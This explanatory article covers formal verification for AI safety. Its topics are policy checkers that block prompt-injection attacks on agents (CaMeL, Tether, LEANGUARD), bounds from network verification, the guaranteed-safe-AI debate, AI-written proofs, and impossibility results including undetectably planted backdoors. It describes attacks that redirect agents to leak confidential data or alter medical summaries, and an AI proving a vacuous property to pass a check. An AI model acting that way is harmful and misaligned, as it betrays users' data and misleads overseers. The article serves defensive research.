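| Slack messaging | 93 | 20 | 48 |

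Using o1, a stronger model of the time, raised the FIDES figure for travel from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose less. But some of the loss is intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy exists to prevent that.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks, and none against any agent with checks on. This result calls for caution because they labelled a data field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a clinic has no such list of where attacks will come from. They also excluded attacks that only changed the wording of a text, although an attacker who altered a kidney summary without redirecting the email might do the most harm.

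Later systems have extended these ideas:

- Garby and colleagues built an agent harness in Lean and proved that secret data can't affect the probabilities of public outputs, except through whether a run finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many as CaMeL did without its policy checks, which halve CaMeL's score. Two of 1,296 attacked runs still succeeded. If the proof and the software under it are sound, those two attacks did something that the theorem doesn't forbid.
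- *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker for small models. Unguarded agents made at least 33 tool calls that the policy forbade, and guarded agents made none, with no significant change in task success. When the checker blocks a call, it looks for a similar permitted one and returns it with a proof that the policy allows it.
- *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents. To complete a reasonable share of tasks, the agents needed extra documentation of what each tool returns, because the planning model writes its program before it sees any results.

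Agents that run shell commands are harder to control, because one command can do almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Google DeepMind, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system to observe its effects. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second, because the "confidential" label moved into the report with the data. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the data as having moved between them, which causes some false alarms.

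In tests on 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless ones, Tether blocked every attack in which it could trace every action. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. It can't follow data through a database or a background process, though it can block such routes entirely. It also can't catch harm that breaks no rule about data flow, such as a wrong dose written into a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

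Lean checks the proofs about Tether's policy engine, but no proof covers the part that translates system activity into the actions the engine evaluates. Sistla and colleagues tested that part by generating chains of file operations, carrying them out in randomly chosen ways, and comparing the engine's decision with the correct one. This is a sensible way to narrow the gap between the description and the system, but it has the same limits as any other test.

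### Proofs about the network itself

A neural network is a precisely defined mathematical function, so researchers can also try to prove properties of it directly. A typical one is that an image classifier gives the same answer after any small change to the pixels.

The main method calculates the range of values that each neuron can take. If a neuron computes 2x − y, where x and y each lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between −1 and 2. A common next step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output lies between 0 and 2. The verifier uses this range to calculate the ranges in the next layer. The ranges become looser from layer to layer because this simple method doesn't account for how x and y depend on each other. If the final range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as "this neuron is on" and "this neuron is off", and recalculates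 the ranges for each. Splitting on forty undecided neurons could produce about a trillion cases.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks that the leading tools attempted to verify. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and a network for avoiding aircraft collisions has about 13,000. The two vision transformers, which resemble language models most in design, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and they classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. For each test image, the tools have 100 seconds to determine whether changing every colour value by up to 1/255 can change the network's answer. Leading language models have many billions of parameters and much less tidy inputs.

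Even in formal verification, the description being checked can differ from the running system. For example, many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues had to specify a software version and a tolerance of 0.0001 to decide whether borderline counterexamples count, and they acknowledge that another setup could give different verdicts.

Language models already have too many possible answers to check each one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead steer a search towards harmful answers to one fixed prompt and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. If the classifier that labels answers as harmful is right, the chance of harm is at least this total. This can prove that a model is dangerous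 on that prompt but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed some harmful answers. An upper limit on the chance of harm still has to come from sampling.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want proof to become the foundation of AI safety as a whole. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Their approach relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A powerful AI that people don't trust could search for the proof, and a simple program could check it.

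*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a research programme for building AI systems with safety guarantees. Such a system needs a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

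The world model doesn't have to be complete, and where its builders are unsure, they can overestimate what might happen. To prove that no unapproved email leaves the clinic, they need to describe the gateway, the network and the accounts. They can assume that the agent will try anything, so they don't need a theory of what determines a language model's actions.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal proofs cannot rule out the most feared harms from AI. A proof applies to a symbolic model, and nobody can model a human body or a society precisely enough, or measure its present state well enough, to prove that an action will do no harm. Stronger AI won't quickly fix this lack of good models and measurements. A certificate for a physical machine also has limited value unless someone inspects the machine to check that it matches the one described.

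Supporters can reply that a cautious world model doesn't need to be precise. That works for the gateway, where assuming the worst about the agent has few drawbacks. It works badly for questions such as whether a dose is safe for a particular patient, because a model that allows for every possible reaction would rule out nearly every drug. A limit on the probability of harm would help, but someone would have to estimate the probabilities from data, and the guarantee would be only as good as those estimates. Hardware that attests which program it is running partly solves the inspection problem, though it can't show that a sensor's readings are accurate. Dickson's objections therefore seem right about open-ended physical harm, but they are much weaker against proofs about software.

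The results by late 2026 fit this division. The policy checkers above are small versions of the programme, with a narrow specification and world model and a real verifier, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for the general behaviour of a leading model.

### When AI writes the proofs

One part of Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast is coming true, because AI agents now write formal proofs about software. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent writes a proof and submits it to Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. If Coq rejects the proof, the agent gets the failing step and the error message and tries again. Coq's kernel alone checks whether the proof is correct, so nobody has to trust the agent. The system in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also rejects any proof that is incomplete or uses a bypass,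 such as a placeholder for an unproved step.

AI can also write verification tools. A verifier called vibecheck, built in two months with Claude Code, came second among 13 tools in this year's neural network verification competition. Relying on it takes more trust than relying on an AI-written proof, because the competition requires a counterexample when a tool reports "violated" but no checkable proof when it reports "holds". A bug in the verifier could produce a false "holds".

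Choosing the right property to prove is no easier when proofs take less work to produce. In a system where the agent can write its own approvals, an AI could still prove that every email has an approval, and the kernel would accept the proof. The kernel would also accept a proof from contradictory assumptions, since anything follows from a contradiction. A reviewer no longer has to read every step of the proof, but still has to read the definitions and assumptions.

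Proofs that take little effort can make a policy easier to read. Tether's policy for its tests has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues say such policies are tedious to write and prone to error. Their software can check that a long policy enforces a short requirement, such as "the agent never accesses secret data", so a manager can read that requirement instead of all the rules.

Rechecking a policy each time it changes also becomes practical. Shivakumar and colleagues tested 51 revisions of permission rules. Their checks, which take about a tenth of a second each, certified all 21 revisions that kept every existing task working and none of the 30 that broke one. But in their report example, a certified change also let the agent send a second email. A revision can keep existing tasks working and still remove a protection, so it needs a separate safety check.

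### What the impossibility results rule out

Three mathematical results each limit what can be proved about AI safety. They are often cited as reasons why proving AI safe is hopeless, but each rules out less than people tend to claim.

**Rice's theorem** (1953) states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this to AGI and concludes that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AGI system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend.

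*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, is true. No checking method can clear every safe program without also clearing some unsafe ones. Limiting how long programs can run makes their safety decidable, but for some programs, a checker that is always correct must run for nearly as long as the limit.

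Neither result rules out a proof about a particular program, such as the clinic's gateway. A checker may also return "unknown" and reject any program it can't clear, though it will then reject some safe programs. It can also block a forbidden action when the program attempts it. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes more from specially constructed cases than from typical ones.

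**The complexity of network verification** limits how quickly it can be done. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can settle every such question in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Proofs for particular networks can still be quick, especially if developers trained those networks to be easy to verify.

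**Undetectable backdoors** limit what an assessor can conclude from inspecting a model. A backdoor lets someone who knows a secret change the model's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can add one to any model so that nobody can feasibly find it by sending queries. For certain training methods based on random features, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions.

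These results rule out a general test that can clear any model from an untrusted trainer. They don't show that any model in use has a backdoor, or that a backdoor could stay hidden from full inspection in every kind of network. An assessor should therefore write "we found no backdoor" rather than "there is no backdoor". The gateway theorem still holds, even for a model with a backdoor.

### How to word an honest claim

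A claim of proof should give the property, the boundary, the assumptions, the version and the checker. For the clinic's gateway, it might read:

- **Property:** Every email that the gateway sends has its own approval, for the same recipient and the same text.
- **Boundary:** The proof covers the gateway's sending rules. It doesn't cover whether the content is correct, whether the doctor read it, or any other way of sending data.
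- **Assumptions:** The gateway handles one request at a time. Only the approval server can issue approvals. The compiler, the operating system and the code that delivers the email work as described.
- **Version:** Gateway 2.4 with policy 3, and a hash of each file.
- **Checker:** Lean 4.31.0 accepted the proof with no unproved steps. The clinic can repeat the check with the supplied files and command.

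The clinic can also use the boundary and the assumptions to decide what to test, such as whether the agent has no other way out. Vendors will be tempted to shorten this for an advertisement, but in the United States they need a reasonable basis for whatever they claim in the shorter version.

| Overstated claim | What is wrong with it | What the vendor could say |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent is provably safe" | It names no property, and the proof concerns the gateway, not the agent | "Our gateway provably sends no email without a matching approval, under these assumptions" |
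| "Formally verified to stop 100% of attacks" | It presents a test score as a theorem and omits the attacks that were out of scope | "In tests, it blocked every attack of these kinds. A separate proof covers the policy engine" |
| "Every release is checked by Lean" | It doesn't say which theorem Lean checked, or how much of the software the theorem covers | "For release 2.4, Lean checked this theorem about the policy core. The code around the core is tested but not proved" |

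*PerMIT* (2026), which describes a way to protect an agent's memory from tampering, comes close to this standard. It lists the theorems checked in Lean separately from the results proved only on paper, which include the probability limits. It also gives the exact versions of Lean and its mathematics library, and the command that repeats the check. Before publication, however, the Lean files needed to run that command were available only on request.
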